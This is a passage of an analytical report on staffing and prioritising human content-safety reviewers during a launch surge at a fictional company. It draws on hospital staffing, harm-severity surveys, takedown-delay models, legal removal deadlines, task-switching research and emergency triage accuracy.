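The low roster was cheap mainly because shifts went unfilled. With limited temporary staff, patients received 6.3 hours of nursing care a day, compared with 7.1 under the average roster and 7.6 under the high one. When temporary staff were unlimited, most of the saving disappeared because the hospital paid them to fill the gaps. Under a low roster, few wards also have nurses to lend, so transfers between wards fail as demand for them rises.

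Net of savings from shorter hospital stays, moving from the low roster to the average one cost about £13,100 per life saved, and moving from average to high cost about £8,700. The simulation didn't model deaths directly. Griffiths and colleagues estimated them from an observational study at one of the hospitals, and using the low end of that study's estimate would raise the £8,700 figure to about £27,000. They also assumed that temporary nurses were as good as permanent ones. If heavy use of temporary staff raises mortality, as some evidence suggests, deaths under the low roster would be 15.1% higher than under the average one, even with unlimited temporary staff.

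Hu, Chan and Dong's rule sets bookings at the 33rd percentile, while this simulation favours the 90th. They differ mainly because of what happens when a manager asks for help and nobody is available. The booking rule can account for this. Suppose a request for an emergency shift succeeds with probability *q*, and a shift that stays empty does harm worth *v* shifts booked ahead. The average loss per missing reviewer is then *qe* + (1 − *q*)*v*, which replaces *e* in the rule. With *e* at 1.8, *v* at 10 and half of all requests failing, the average is 5.9. The rule then sets bookings at the 83rd percentile, or 50 reviewers in the launch example instead of 27.

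Transferring staff between wards made less difference than the roster. When Griffiths and colleagues banned transfers, the cost per life saved by the high roster rose by only about £2,500. But their simulation drew demand at random for each ward and shift independently, whereas a launch brings ten days of high demand in a row. People who agree to one extra shift may not agree to work extra for that long.

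### When surge staff are safety reviewers

New reviewers have to learn the company's policies before they can help with a surge, whereas emergency nurses who take an extra shift are already trained. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the review system. Meta's *How review teams are trained* gives the same minimum. Eighty hours is ten eight-hour days, as long as the fictional company's launch. A reviewer who finished training just before the launch would provide only 60 productive hours of review during it. A course on deepfakes alone could be shorter, but people who start it on the first day of a surge will miss part of the peak.

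*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) shows how to simulate this delay in its model of intensive-care staffing. Nurses in the model start work a fixed number of hours after the manager requests them and stay for a fixed shift. For reviewers, the delay would include training and background checks, and the "shift" might be a contract of several months.

The company could shorten the notice period by training people beforehand and paying them to be on call, an option that Hu, Chan and Dong discuss for nurses. Suppose keeping someone on call costs 0.1 per day, calling them in costs another 1.8, an unfilled shift does harm worth 10, and everyone on call comes when asked. Booking someone for a shift instead of keeping them on call costs an extra 0.9 and saves 1.8 if they are needed, so the company should book people until the chance of needing more falls to one half. Adding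 one more person to the on-call pool costs 0.1 and saves 8.2 if the company would otherwise run short, so the pool should grow until the chance of running short falls to about 1%. In the launch example, the company books 30 reviewers and keeps 29 on call. The 0.1 has to cover training as well as pay, which is realistic only if the company can use the same people for several launches. Former reviewers and current staff willing to work overtime would be the cheapest people to keep on call.

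Access rules may bar temporary staff from the queue that needs them. Microsoft gives specialised teams extra training for child sexual exploitation, and OpenAI plans to leave its most serious cases to a small vetted group. A company can send surge staff to an easier queue and move that queue's experienced reviewers to the restricted one. If 24 temporary reviewers, working at 70% speed, take over fraud's 100 hours of work a day, all 19 fraud reviewers are free to move to deepfakes, where they would supply about 80 hours of review a day at the same 70% speed. Sending the 24 temporary reviewers to deepfakes instead would supply about 101 hours, so the swap provides 21 fewer hours a day but keeps new people away from private and disturbing material.

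Limits on exposure to sexual abuse material can matter even more than the number of reviewers. Microsoft offers its reviewers counselling and builds well-being options into their tools. A company might also limit how long anyone spends on this material each day. Suppose the fictional company hires 34 fully trained reviewers, for a total of 94, and limits each to three hours a day on deepfakes and child sexual exploitation combined. Those two queues need 360 hours of review a day, but 94 people can supply only 282. The other 78 hours would wait, even though the reviewers would have 82 hours left over after finishing the violence and fraud queues.

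## What delay costs in each harm area

In the example, the decision to leave fraud reviewers where they are depends on invented delay costs of 3 units an hour for a fraud case and 5 for a deepfake. A real team has to estimate these numbers. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which draws on talks between Britain's communications regulator and six online services, describes services ordering cases much as Meta does, by popularity, severity and the likelihood of a violation. Putting popularity first may protect more people than putting severity first, but from milder harm. A delay cost combines these factors in one number, so the team must judge how bad each harm is and how fast it builds up.

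### How bad each harm is

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts, mostly in content moderation. Each person sorted 20 cards describing types of harmful content, from spam to child grooming, by severity. Nearly everyone put direct harm to children first, and most placed it above coordinated attacks on many adults. Participants also judged a harm worse if the victim had no choice, if it affected many people or if it called for an urgent response.

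Respondents disagreed on whether harm is worse in private or in public, so their answers don't settle how a chatbot conversation compares with a public post. Industry experts took content promoting self-injury and eating disorders more seriously than ordinary users did, so the weight a company gives each harm will depend on whom it asks.

Scheuerman and colleagues say they cannot tell how much worse one harm is than another. An index rule needs those ratios. In the example, the harms from most to least severe are violence, child sexual exploitation, deepfakes and fraud, with delay costs of 40, 24, 5 and 3. A team that knew only the order might use 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead. Multiplying these by the number of cases a reviewer decides per hour gives scores of 16, 15, 40 and 12. Deepfakes would then come first and take 300 of the 360 daily hours. Violence would get the other 60 and child sexual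 exploitation would get none, even though the order of severity is the same.

The same four researchers tried to measure the ratios in a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*). They showed each participant 33 of 66 types of harmful content and asked what fine they would impose on the person who posted each type and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. Participants could enter any sum. They also rated how upsetting each type was on a five-point scale.

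Among Americans, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait in money, but only 1.88 times as high on the five-point scale. If a team used the five-point scores as delay costs, the cμ rule would rank clickbait above child exploitation imagery if reviewers could decide clickbait cases twice as fast.

Countries also disagreed about the order. The table gives the median rank of the harms in five broad categories, where 1 is the most severe of the 66.

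| Category | All participants | Country ranking it most severe | Country ranking it least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as children | 10 | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 |
| Violence | 31 | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |

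Financial harm ranked above violence in every country, which would surprise a team that treats fraud as its least urgent queue. But the violence category includes gory images and sadism, and a picture of violence is different from a threat to commit it. Agreement was strongest on the most and least severe harms and weakest on those in between. For 18 of the 66 types of harm, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart. Each country had only about 100 ratings per type, so some of that spread is probably due to chance.

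The money ratios can't be used directly as delay costs either. Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became zero and the highest 550,000, and subtracting the lowest answer changes the ratios between the others. If someone set fines of $100, $200 and $1,000 for three posts, the worst post's fine was five times the middle one's, but it becomes nine times as large after rescaling. The questions were also about a whole post, while a delay cost is the harm from one more hour of waiting.

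A company could ask its policy staff and victims' organisations how many fraud cases could each wait an extra hour in exchange for deciding one violence case an hour sooner. Using the example's figures for harm from delay, the answer is about 13.

### How harm builds up while a case waits

Harm that depends on views happens mostly soon after a post goes up. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, measure this with a *half-life*, the time it takes a post to attract half of the posts it will directly prompt. They quote half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

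These differences are large enough to reorder the queues. In the example, the expiry rate for deepfakes implies a half-life of about three and a half hours. With Instagram's half-life and the same 5 units of harm an hour, the deepfake queue's cμ/θ score would rise from 500 to about 2,900, above fraud's 1,800. With Facebook's half-life, the score would fall to about 250.

Schneider and Rizoiu then model the effect of removing harmful posts. In their model, each harmful post directly prompts n more on average, and each of those prompts another n. If n is below one, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected number of posts in it, including the first, is 1/(1 − n). Removing a post after a given time prevents the posts it would have prompted later, which lowers n.

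The model was fitted to tweets from late 2022 under two hashtags. For #climatescam, n was typically 0.75, so the average chain contained four posts. Removal after 24 hours lowers n to about 0.65 and shortens the average chain to about 2.8 posts, a 29% reduction. For #americafirst, n was 0.44 and the reduction was 13%. The other rows in the table use the same formula with different times.

| Time to removal | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
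|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |

A second day of delay does far less harm than the first. Late removal still prevents some harm, because about 14% of the posts that a tweet directly prompts appear after the first day. The half-life under #climatescam was only seven and a half minutes, so a constant expiry rate, like the one in the cμ/θ rule, would leave almost no harm to prevent by then.

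The figures assume that moderators also remove every harmful follow-up post, each after the same delay. If they removed only the original post, still after 24 hours, the reduction for #climatescam would be about 10% instead of 29%. An overloaded team should therefore have software find and remove copies once a reviewer has decided the first case.

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from speed. They simulated posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts with different average removal delays. Removal prevented about 95% or more of the exposure to illegal content when it took less than nine hours on average, and about 60% when it took one day. Beyond an average of 46 days, it made almost no difference. Copies explain part of the gap between the two studies, because removal in this simulation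 deletes a post from every feed at once. Removal times also vary randomly around the average, so many posts disappear well before the first day is over.

Neither model suits a threat or a suicide, where the harm happens once. The expected harm from an hour's delay is the harm of the event multiplied by three probabilities: that the case is real, that the event happens in that hour, and that a review would have prevented it. If one violence case in 100 is real, a real attack has a 1% chance of happening in any given hour, and review prevents half of attacks, each hour of waiting adds an expected 0.00005 attacks. The example's delay cost of 40 then implies that an attack counts for 800,000 units. If all three probabilities were too low by a factor of two, the true delay cost would be 320. If all three were too high by that factor, it would be 5, and violence would rank below deepfakes under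 both index rules.

An hourly average also fails when someone threatens harm on a specific date. If a user threatens an attack on Friday, a review on Tuesday may be as useful as one on Monday, provided the police still have time to act, but a review on Saturday is too late to help the victims. Such a case needs its own deadline, set early enough for a response.

Fraud and grooming continue until someone stops the account. The harm from each hour of delay may stay level for days, or rise as a fraudster finds more victims or a groomer gains a child's trust. Half-lives are little help in estimating either, because they measure how posts spread. For fraud, a company could estimate the hourly harm from accounts it has already closed, by counting the new victims in each hour after the first flag. That estimate would leave out the fraudsters it never caught, who may have done more damage.

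Fraud can also last much longer than the 50 hours in the example. Truong and colleagues estimated that illegal fraud content stayed on TikTok for 54 days on average, compared with 6 days for intimate images shared without consent. At 3 units of harm an hour, a fraud case lasting 54 days would do about 3,900 units of harm instead of 150. But a scam can stay online long after it has stopped attracting victims, so the harm probably lasts less than 54 days.

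### Legal deadlines

Some cases have a legal deadline, however much or little harm a delay would do. Under the US Take It Down Act, platforms have 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without consent and any known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule, which took effect for platforms on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content, which probably includes a video generator with a social feed but may not include a private chatbot. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and to make it easy for people to track their requests.

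The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires platforms to remove an item within one hour of a national authority's order. A company that could receive such an order needs someone available at all times. Covering 168 hours a week takes more than four full-time employees, even if no order ever arrives.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours for platforms to act, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as its limit. As Truong and colleagues explain, the Act requires platforms to handle reports "in a timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously". It replaced stricter national laws, such as Germany's, which required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. Platforms must also give priority to reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national authorities recognise as experts in illegal content. A trusted flagger's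 report of counterfeit goods could therefore go ahead of an ordinary user's report of a more harmful scam.

British rules deal more directly with how a company organises its reviewers. Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) recommends that every service remove illegal content swiftly. For services that are large or face several kinds of risk, it adds measures on performance targets, prioritisation and resourcing. Those services should also know how often each kind of illegal content normally appears, so that they notice unusual increases and report them to their most senior governance body. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the law, but it may take other measures if it records how they meet its duties.

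In June 2026, Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* proposed a written protocol for crises, with warning signs to monitor and a response team ready to deploy. It would apply to surges in terrorism, hate, threats or foreign interference that accompany a serious threat to public safety. A surge of deepfakes after a product launch would not normally qualify, though a company could still use the protocol to respond.

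### How a deadline distorts priorities

An index rule compares the harm that different reviews would prevent, but a team under a deadline may look only at the share of cases it decides on time. During the launch, deepfakes get 100 reviewer hours a day under the cμ/θ rule, enough to decide 2,000 of each day's 6,000 new cases. If every case had a 48-hour deadline and reviewers took the oldest first, only the first day's cases, 10% of the total, would meet it. If they instead abandoned every case they couldn't decide in time, they would meet the deadline in about a third of cases with the same amount of work.

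Closing a case that is 49 hours old does not improve that statistic, but the victim still wants the image removed and the company still has a duty to remove it. Abandoning late deepfake cases may do little further damage, since most of the harm comes early. If fraud had the same target, reviewers would abandon the accounts that had gone longest without a review, and some of those would still be used to defraud people.

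Fines can also lead a company to move reviewers away from more harmful content. If all 4,000 deepfakes left undecided each day were valid removal requests, and each missed deadline counted as one violation, the company could face penalties of about $212 million a day. To avoid them, it would have to review every deepfake on time, which would leave nobody to review violence or fraud. In the example, daily harm would rise from 100,000 units to 500,000.

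The company should therefore set aside enough reviewer time for cases with a legal deadline before it applies an index rule to the rest. If 600 of the 6,000 daily deepfakes are valid requests, reviewing them takes 30 hours. The deepfake queue already has 100 reviewer hours a day, so its reviewers can meet the deadline by taking those cases first. Reviewers from other harm areas would have to help only if valid requests exceeded 2,000 a day.

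A tight deadline may also push reviewers to remove too much. Truong and colleagues warn that platforms facing fines may take down lawful content to be safe, and suggest making doubtful items less visible until someone has time to assess them. This would help an overloaded team by reducing the harm an item can do while it waits. It would also reduce the audience for lawful posts, so the company would still owe the people who posted them a prompt decision.

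### Testing whether a reallocation survives wrong weights

A team can check whether uncertainty about its weights matters by changing them and recalculating where reviewers should go. The table compares two plans with fraud's delay cost during the launch halved and doubled. The first plan keeps fraud's full 100 hours a day, and the second moves those hours to deepfakes. Both plans fully staff the other two queues and assume that reviewers work at full speed everywhere.

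| Fraud's delay cost per hour | Daily harm if fraud keeps its reviewers | Daily harm if they move to deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 410,000 |

Keeping reviewers on fraud is better in every row. Doubling fraud's delay cost lifts fraud above violence in the cμ/θ ranking, but no reviewer moves because both queues already have enough reviewer hours. A team should therefore check the allocation as well as the ranking. Moving the reviewers is better only if fraud's delay cost is below about 0.83, or if fraud cases stop doing harm after less than 14 hours on average instead of 50.

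Several weights may be wrong at once. Halving, keeping or doubling the delay weight of each of the four harm areas gives 81 combinations. The best allocation changes only in the nine where fraud's weight is halved and deepfakes' weight is doubled. In those nine, keeping reviewers on fraud leads to only about 5% more harm than moving them to deepfakes. If fraud reviewers work at 70% speed on deepfakes, as in the earlier example, keeping them on fraud is best in all 81 combinations.

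The answer depends much more on fraud's delay cost if cases don't expire and the team uses the cμ rule. In the earlier break-even example, a fraud reviewer's move to deepfakes had to last 12.5 working hours to be worthwhile. If fraud's delay cost is half as high, 6.8 hours are enough. If it is twice as high, the reviewer scores 72 on fraud and only 70 on deepfakes, so the move is never worthwhile. Deepfakes still rank above fraud because a practised deepfake reviewer scores 100, so a manager who moved people based only on the ranking would increase the total harm.

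The test also shows which weights need more research. Under the cμ/θ rule, the estimated delay cost for child sexual exploitation could be 24 times too high before that queue's priority fell to the level of deepfakes, so a rough estimate is enough. Fraud and deepfakes are closer in priority, and surveys don't support a single weight for deepfakes. Jiang and colleagues found that Egyptians ranked intimate images shared without consent as more severe than people in other countries did, while Americans and Brazilians ranked them as less severe. A company with users in all three countries should run the test with both a high and a low weight for deepfakes.

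## How switching tasks affects speed and accuracy

The break-even times for moving a reviewer depend on two more invented numbers: four hours lost at each end of the move, and 70% of normal speed in between. Research on task switching can help replace those numbers, but it covers three separate losses. A reviewer may lose seconds at each change of task, work slowly for hours or days in an unfamiliar harm area, and make more mistakes.

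### Seconds lost at each change

Psychologists measure the effect of a single switch with simple tasks. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, describe an early experiment from 1927 in which Jersild gave people columns of two-digit numbers. For some columns they added 6 to every number, and for others they alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3. People took longer on the alternating columns, and the difference was larger when the arithmetic was harder, such as adding 17 and subtracting 13.

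The extra time divided by the number of switches is usually a fraction of a second when the rules are easy. Rubinstein and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind, two with arithmetic and two with sorting geometric shapes. Each switch added more time when the rules were complex, and less when a visual cue showed people which task came next. Neither effect changed the size of the other, so the researchers argue that people switch in two separate steps, first setting a new goal and then calling up its rules. Calling up the rules seemed to take longer when people switched from a familiar task to an unfamiliar one than when they switched back.

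Advance warning of a task switch reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it. *Task switching* (Monsell, 2003) reviews experiments in which people were slower and usually made more errors just after a switch, even when they had time to prepare. Some of this effect remained after ten seconds' notice. This seems to be partly because the old task's rules stay active for a while and interfere with the new ones.

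People also slow down when they merely expect a switch. According to LaPlume and colleagues (2022), people doing a mixture of tasks are slower even when the same task comes up twice in a row. This slowdown, called the *mixing cost*, tends to be larger than the slowdown from the switch itself. A reviewer who takes fraud and deepfake cases from one combined queue could therefore be a little slower on all of them.

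These losses are small compared with the time a case takes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites 600 to 800 items a day for platform moderators, or about 36 to 48 seconds each. If a moderator handling 800 items lost a full second on each one, the loss would be under 3% of the day. For a reviewer who spends three minutes on each deepfake, the same one-second loss would be about 0.6%.

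The seconds lost per switch in these experiments would seriously underestimate the time a reviewer loses by moving to a new harm area. Participants already knew both tasks, so the delay includes recalling a rule but not learning one. If a fraud reviewer lost only one second moving to deepfakes and another moving back, and worked at full speed in between, the break-even formula would justify the move after about two seconds. A manager relying on that estimate would move people far too often.

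### What changing tasks costs at work

Losses from switching tasks are larger in field records than in laboratory studies. Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, studied 111 people who processed home loans at Shinsei Bank in Japan from June 2007 to December 2009. The work had 17 stages, such as checking scans and entering tax data, and the average task took 2.7 minutes. Software gave each worker the next task and reassigned people when a stage backed up, much as an index rule would.

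Across 598,393 tasks, the first task after a change of stage took about 9% longer than usual and the second about 6% longer. Together, these delays add about 25 seconds for tasks of average length. If all 60 reviewers at the fictional company changed harm area at every case and each case took 9% longer, the team would complete about 330 hours of normal work in its 360 hours a day. That would still cover the normal daily load of 310 hours, but the delays would use more than half of the 50 spare hours.

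Workers' loss on the first task after changing stages shrank with practice. On the fitted curve, it fell from about 14% for someone who had never changed before to about 5% after some 1,500 changes. A bank worker could make that many changes within a few years, but a reviewer who moved once a week would need almost thirty years.

Uncertainty about Gino's research has since led to the Many Co-Authors project, which invited all 143 of her co-authors to report where the data in their joint papers came from. That uncertainty is a reason to compare the bank result with other studies, though it is not evidence against the bank data.

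One of those studies, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), also separates the effect of repetition from the effect of arranging it. It analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Each doctor had a queue in a set order but could pick cases out of turn, and many grouped similar cases together. Because the hospital system assigned cases to doctors at random, similar cases also sometimes followed one another by chance. These chance runs made doctors faster, but grouping the cases themselves slowed them down.

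In the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues, a chance repeat of the same type of case saved about 1% of reading time in most versions of the model and up to 3% in others. Leaving the queue order slowed a doctor with no experience by 5% to 11%, depending on the version. In one version, a new doctor who took a similar case out of order saved nearly 3% from the repetition but lost 8% from leaving the order. Experience reduced the loss. *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, an early report by Pearson, put the loss higher, at 13%, and the total at 2,494 hours a year.

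A safety team should let software group similar cases and hand them out one at a time, so that reviewers don't browse the queue for the next one. The gain from grouping is too small to justify delaying an urgent case so it can be reviewed with similar ones. Ibanez and colleagues found that choosing the quickest cases first was especially bad for productivity.

*Collaboration, Interruptions, and Changeover Times* (Gurvich, O'Leary and colleagues, 2020) combined direct observation of hospital physicians with records from their pagers. Physicians often broke off writing a patient's notes to talk to a colleague, then had to find their place again. In the paper's model, physicians lose five minutes per patient per day this way, or 20% of the total time they spend on each patient. A physician with 14 patients loses more than an hour a day.

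In *How Digital and Physical Care Team Interaction Affect Processing Times*, Gurvich, Wang and colleagues (2017) estimated that removing interruptions would save 3.5 minutes per patient, or 13%, while keeping care teams small and stable would save 7.8 minutes, or 29%. This was a case study, and they want the findings checked in other settings. But it suggests that breaking up teams can slow work more than interruptions do, and reassigning reviewers breaks up at least two teams.

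The physicians' loss comes from stopping partway through a task, so it applies to a reviewer who leaves a half-read violence case to help with deepfakes. A team can avoid most of this loss by letting reviewers finish their current case. The company's minutes-per-case figure already includes ordinary interruptions, so a planner should count only the interruptions that the launch adds.

### Slower work in an unfamiliar area

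None of these figures covers the slow first days in a new area. The bank data offer a rough guide, because workers started new stages without specialised training. Beginners at a stage worked at roughly 80% to 90% of their eventual top speed there, depending on the version of the model. Deciding whether a conversation is grooming is harder than copying figures from a form, so a reviewer new to a harm area probably starts at a lower percentage of their top speed.

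Specialising seems to help with longer tasks as well. Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, studied 88 people who handled 5,711 software maintenance tasks. Specialising made them more productive, and too much variety could hinder them. Staats and Gino report that fixing a software fault took two and a half days on average, so this work is closer to a long investigation than to a three-minute deepfake case.

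Staats and Gino argue that varied work makes people faster in the long run. Within one day, a specialist does their hundredth task 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for someone who has split the day among four stages. But over 10,000 tasks, or about 100 working days, Staats and Gino calculate that the person with varied work would be 23% faster, perhaps because lessons from one stage help with another or because variety reduces boredom.

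The 23% is doubtful. Few workers did close to 10,000 tasks at a single stage (the average was about 2,300), and on the fitted curve a specialist with that much practice works more slowly than a beginner. At 5,000 tasks in total, which is close to the average worker's experience, the two strategies are almost equal under the same coefficients, before counting changeovers. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that regular turns in a second area need not make a reviewer slower in their first. The company could have fraud reviewers spend a day on deepfakes every few weeks before a launch, and keep each person on one area within the day.

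### Errors and fatigue

Accuracy can be lower at the start of a run of cases, even when they are all the same type. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports on 121,652 breast-screening exams that 15 radiologists read in batches. The radiologists wrongly flagged 15.5% of healthy patients on the first exam of a batch and 10.5% after three exams in a row. The share of cancers found barely changed. Reading time fell from 2.8 minutes to 2.2 in longer batches.

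Those false-positive rates are unadjusted, and the radiologists were returning from a gap, not from other work. But a reviewer who changes queues several times a day has just as many first cases after a switch, and in moderation a false positive may mean a ban for someone who did nothing wrong.

Interruptions may slow people down without making them less accurate. Imaging Technology News' *What is the cost of interrupting a radiologist?* (2018) describes a study in which typical interruptions made on-call radiologists spend longer on a case and changed what they looked at, but did not make their diagnoses less accurate.

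People who do one task for a long time may stop noticing things. AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?* describes a randomised trial in England that tested this with 360 readers and 1.2 million mammograms at 46 centres. Two readers examine every mammogram, and the trial changed the order so that the two would be most alert on different cases. This did not significantly change how many cancers they found, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Changing order of mammogram readings not linked to improved cancer detection rate*. In batches of more than 40, readers called back fewer patients as time went on.

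Harder material may be more tiring. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a pattern in which readers find more disease early in a session, level off and then find less. The largest effect came from a set of 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. Sets of 27 to 50 mammograms did not show the pattern. A deepfake reviewer at the fictional company decides 120 cases a day under pressure to hurry, which is more like reading the CT scans than the mammograms.

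Workload also affects speed. At the bank, tasks took about 8% less time when the current load was one standard deviation above average, but about 5% more when the load over the previous four hours had been similarly high. Current and recent load usually rose together, so most of the time saved by hurrying was lost within half a day.

### What is known about content reviewers

No public study appears to have followed safety reviewers from one harm area into another and measured their speed or accuracy. The closest evidence concerns reviewers in their usual work. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers re-checked 500 comments that trained reviewers had already judged, including 100 flagged under each of four policies and 100 that the reviewers had passed. They found that 0% to 2% of the flagged comments may not have broken the rules, while 8% of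 the passed comments may have.

Samples of 100 are too small to show whether reviewers are more accurate under one policy than another, and the true rate behind the 8% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The checkers were not trained reviewers and lacked context that the reviewers had seen. The study still gives a reason to sample the cases that visiting reviewers dismiss, because checking only their bans would miss the more common kind of mistake.

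Some apparent mistakes are disagreements that practice doesn't remove. *Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which volunteer moderators of online communities disagreed with each other on 13% and 23% of cases. If a reassigned reviewer disagrees with a regular reviewer on 15% of deepfakes, a manager can't tell whether that rate is unusually high until two regular reviewers have judged the same cases.

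A company can measure this before a launch. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) scores generalist reviewers against experts by the share of the generalists' removals that were right and the share of violations they caught. Simple agreement with the experts would be a poor test in ordinary traffic, because violations are rare and a reviewer who approved everything would agree nearly all the time.

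Evidence on disturbing material is similarly limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a mental health study, surveyed 19 content moderators in the United States who spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Of them, 18 handled sexual content, 17 handled physical or sexual abuse of children, and 15 handled terrorism. Most already covered several disturbing areas, so moving to another queue may not give a reviewer a break from such material. How exposure changes a reviewer's speed or accuracy in each harm area remains unknown.

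### Numbers for a reallocation model

The hours lost at the start and end of a move and the visiting reviewer's relative speed both depend mainly on how well the reviewer already knows the area. The table gives a range for each, along with the break-even time under the cμ rule for moving a fraud reviewer to deepfakes, calculated at the best and worst ends of those ranges.

| Reviewer's experience of the new area | Hours lost on arrival | Hours lost on return | Relative speed | Break-even (working hours) |
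|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked there in the past few weeks | 0–1 | 0–1 | 90–100% | 0–2.3 |
| Trained, but out of practice | 2–8 | 0–4 | 70–90% | 3.3–21 |
| No training | 16–80 | 0–4 | 50–80% | 29–296 |

The top row is close to a measured value, but the lower rows are estimates. In the top row, the bank's 25 seconds would round to zero, and the extra hour allows for logging in to other tools and reading policy changes. The upper limit for someone with no training is Facebook's minimum of 80 hours of training for new reviewers, and the 16-hour figure assumes that training on one policy takes a fifth as long. The bank's beginners worked at 80% to 90% of their best speed. That range is the upper limit on relative speed in the bottom row because safety review is harder than the bank's work. Losses on return are smaller because reviewers already know the rules.

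The fictional fraud reviewer, who loses four hours at each end of the reassignment and works at 70% speed, fits the middle row. At the midpoint of every range, a reviewer who is out of practice breaks even after about 11 working hours, or two shifts. A reviewer with no training needs about 110 working hours, nearly twice the 60 in the launch.

Mistakes can reduce a visitor's relative speed further. At 70% speed, a visitor decides 14 deepfakes an hour, which saves a practised reviewer 42 minutes. If one decision in ten is a mistake that a practised reviewer would not have made, and each mistake leads to a ten-minute appeal, the appeals use up 14 of those minutes. The visitor's effective speed is then 47%, and the break-even time rises from 12.5 working hours to 31. These figures leave out harm from violations that the visitor dismisses and nobody appeals, so a team should first send visitors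 to cases where a wrong dismissal does the least damage.

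## Evidence from overloaded hospitals

No public study has followed safety reviewers through an overload. Hospitals have been overloaded many times, and their records show how long each patient waited, how busy the staff were and whether the patient lived. Researchers have used these records to test assumptions behind the earlier calculations, such as whether a severity score puts cases in the right order and whether people work at the same pace as the queue grows.

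### How often triage is wrong

When a patient reaches an emergency department, a nurse decides how urgently they need care, a process called *triage*. More than 70% of American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level I is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level II is for others at high risk. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of resources they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. Patients who need two or more are level III, those who need one are level IV, and those who need none are level V.

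Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the urgency level nurses chose with the care each patient went on to receive, using 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. By that standard, nurses put 32.2% of patients at the wrong level, rating 28.9% as too urgent and 3.3% as not urgent enough.

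The 3.3% looks small only because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical treatment, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, nurses had placed 65.9% in the top two levels. The rest, including people with strokes and septic shock, waited with less urgent patients.

After adjustment for vital signs, age and other illnesses, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be given too low a level. The risk was about 37% higher for patients who had recently been in intensive care than for others. In about a fifth of the serious misses, a level III patient needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of those patients were taking drugs that lower blood sugar. An alert on the nurse's screen might have caught some of these misses.

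Treatment is an imperfect measure of need. A patient whose illness nobody recognised may have gone untreated and would then count as correctly triaged. Other patients got worse after triage in ways no nurse could have predicted. The index has also had a new version since 2023, which the study doesn't cover.

Software that scores flagged cases also has to find a few urgent ones among many. Suppose 12 of the fictional company's 400 daily violence cases are urgent, and its software is as accurate as the nurses, who kept 83.4% of non-critical patients out of the top two levels. The software would put about 8 urgent cases in the top group, along with 64 that aren't urgent, and reviewers would need 18 hours to read them all. The other 4 urgent cases would be among the remaining 328, which would take another 82 hours. If the launch takes away those 82 hours, reviewers won't read any of the 328 cases,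 including the 4 urgent ones.

Software may triage better than nurses. Sax and colleagues cite an electronic system that was more sensitive than the index at identifying patients who needed admission. Hospitals can count the patients their triage missed because they eventually treat nearly everyone. A safety team that reads only high-scoring cases doesn't see the harmful ones its software scored too low, so the software will look more accurate than it is. The team can correct for this with the random sampling described earlier, using a sample large enough to compare miss rates between languages and times of day. Time of day matters because nurses more often rated patients as too urgent or not urgent enough outside office hours.

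### Faster at first, then slower

*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) examines two very different jobs at one large American teaching hospital. It analyses about 17,000 trips by porters, who move patients around the building, and 2,740 stays in the heart and chest surgery unit.

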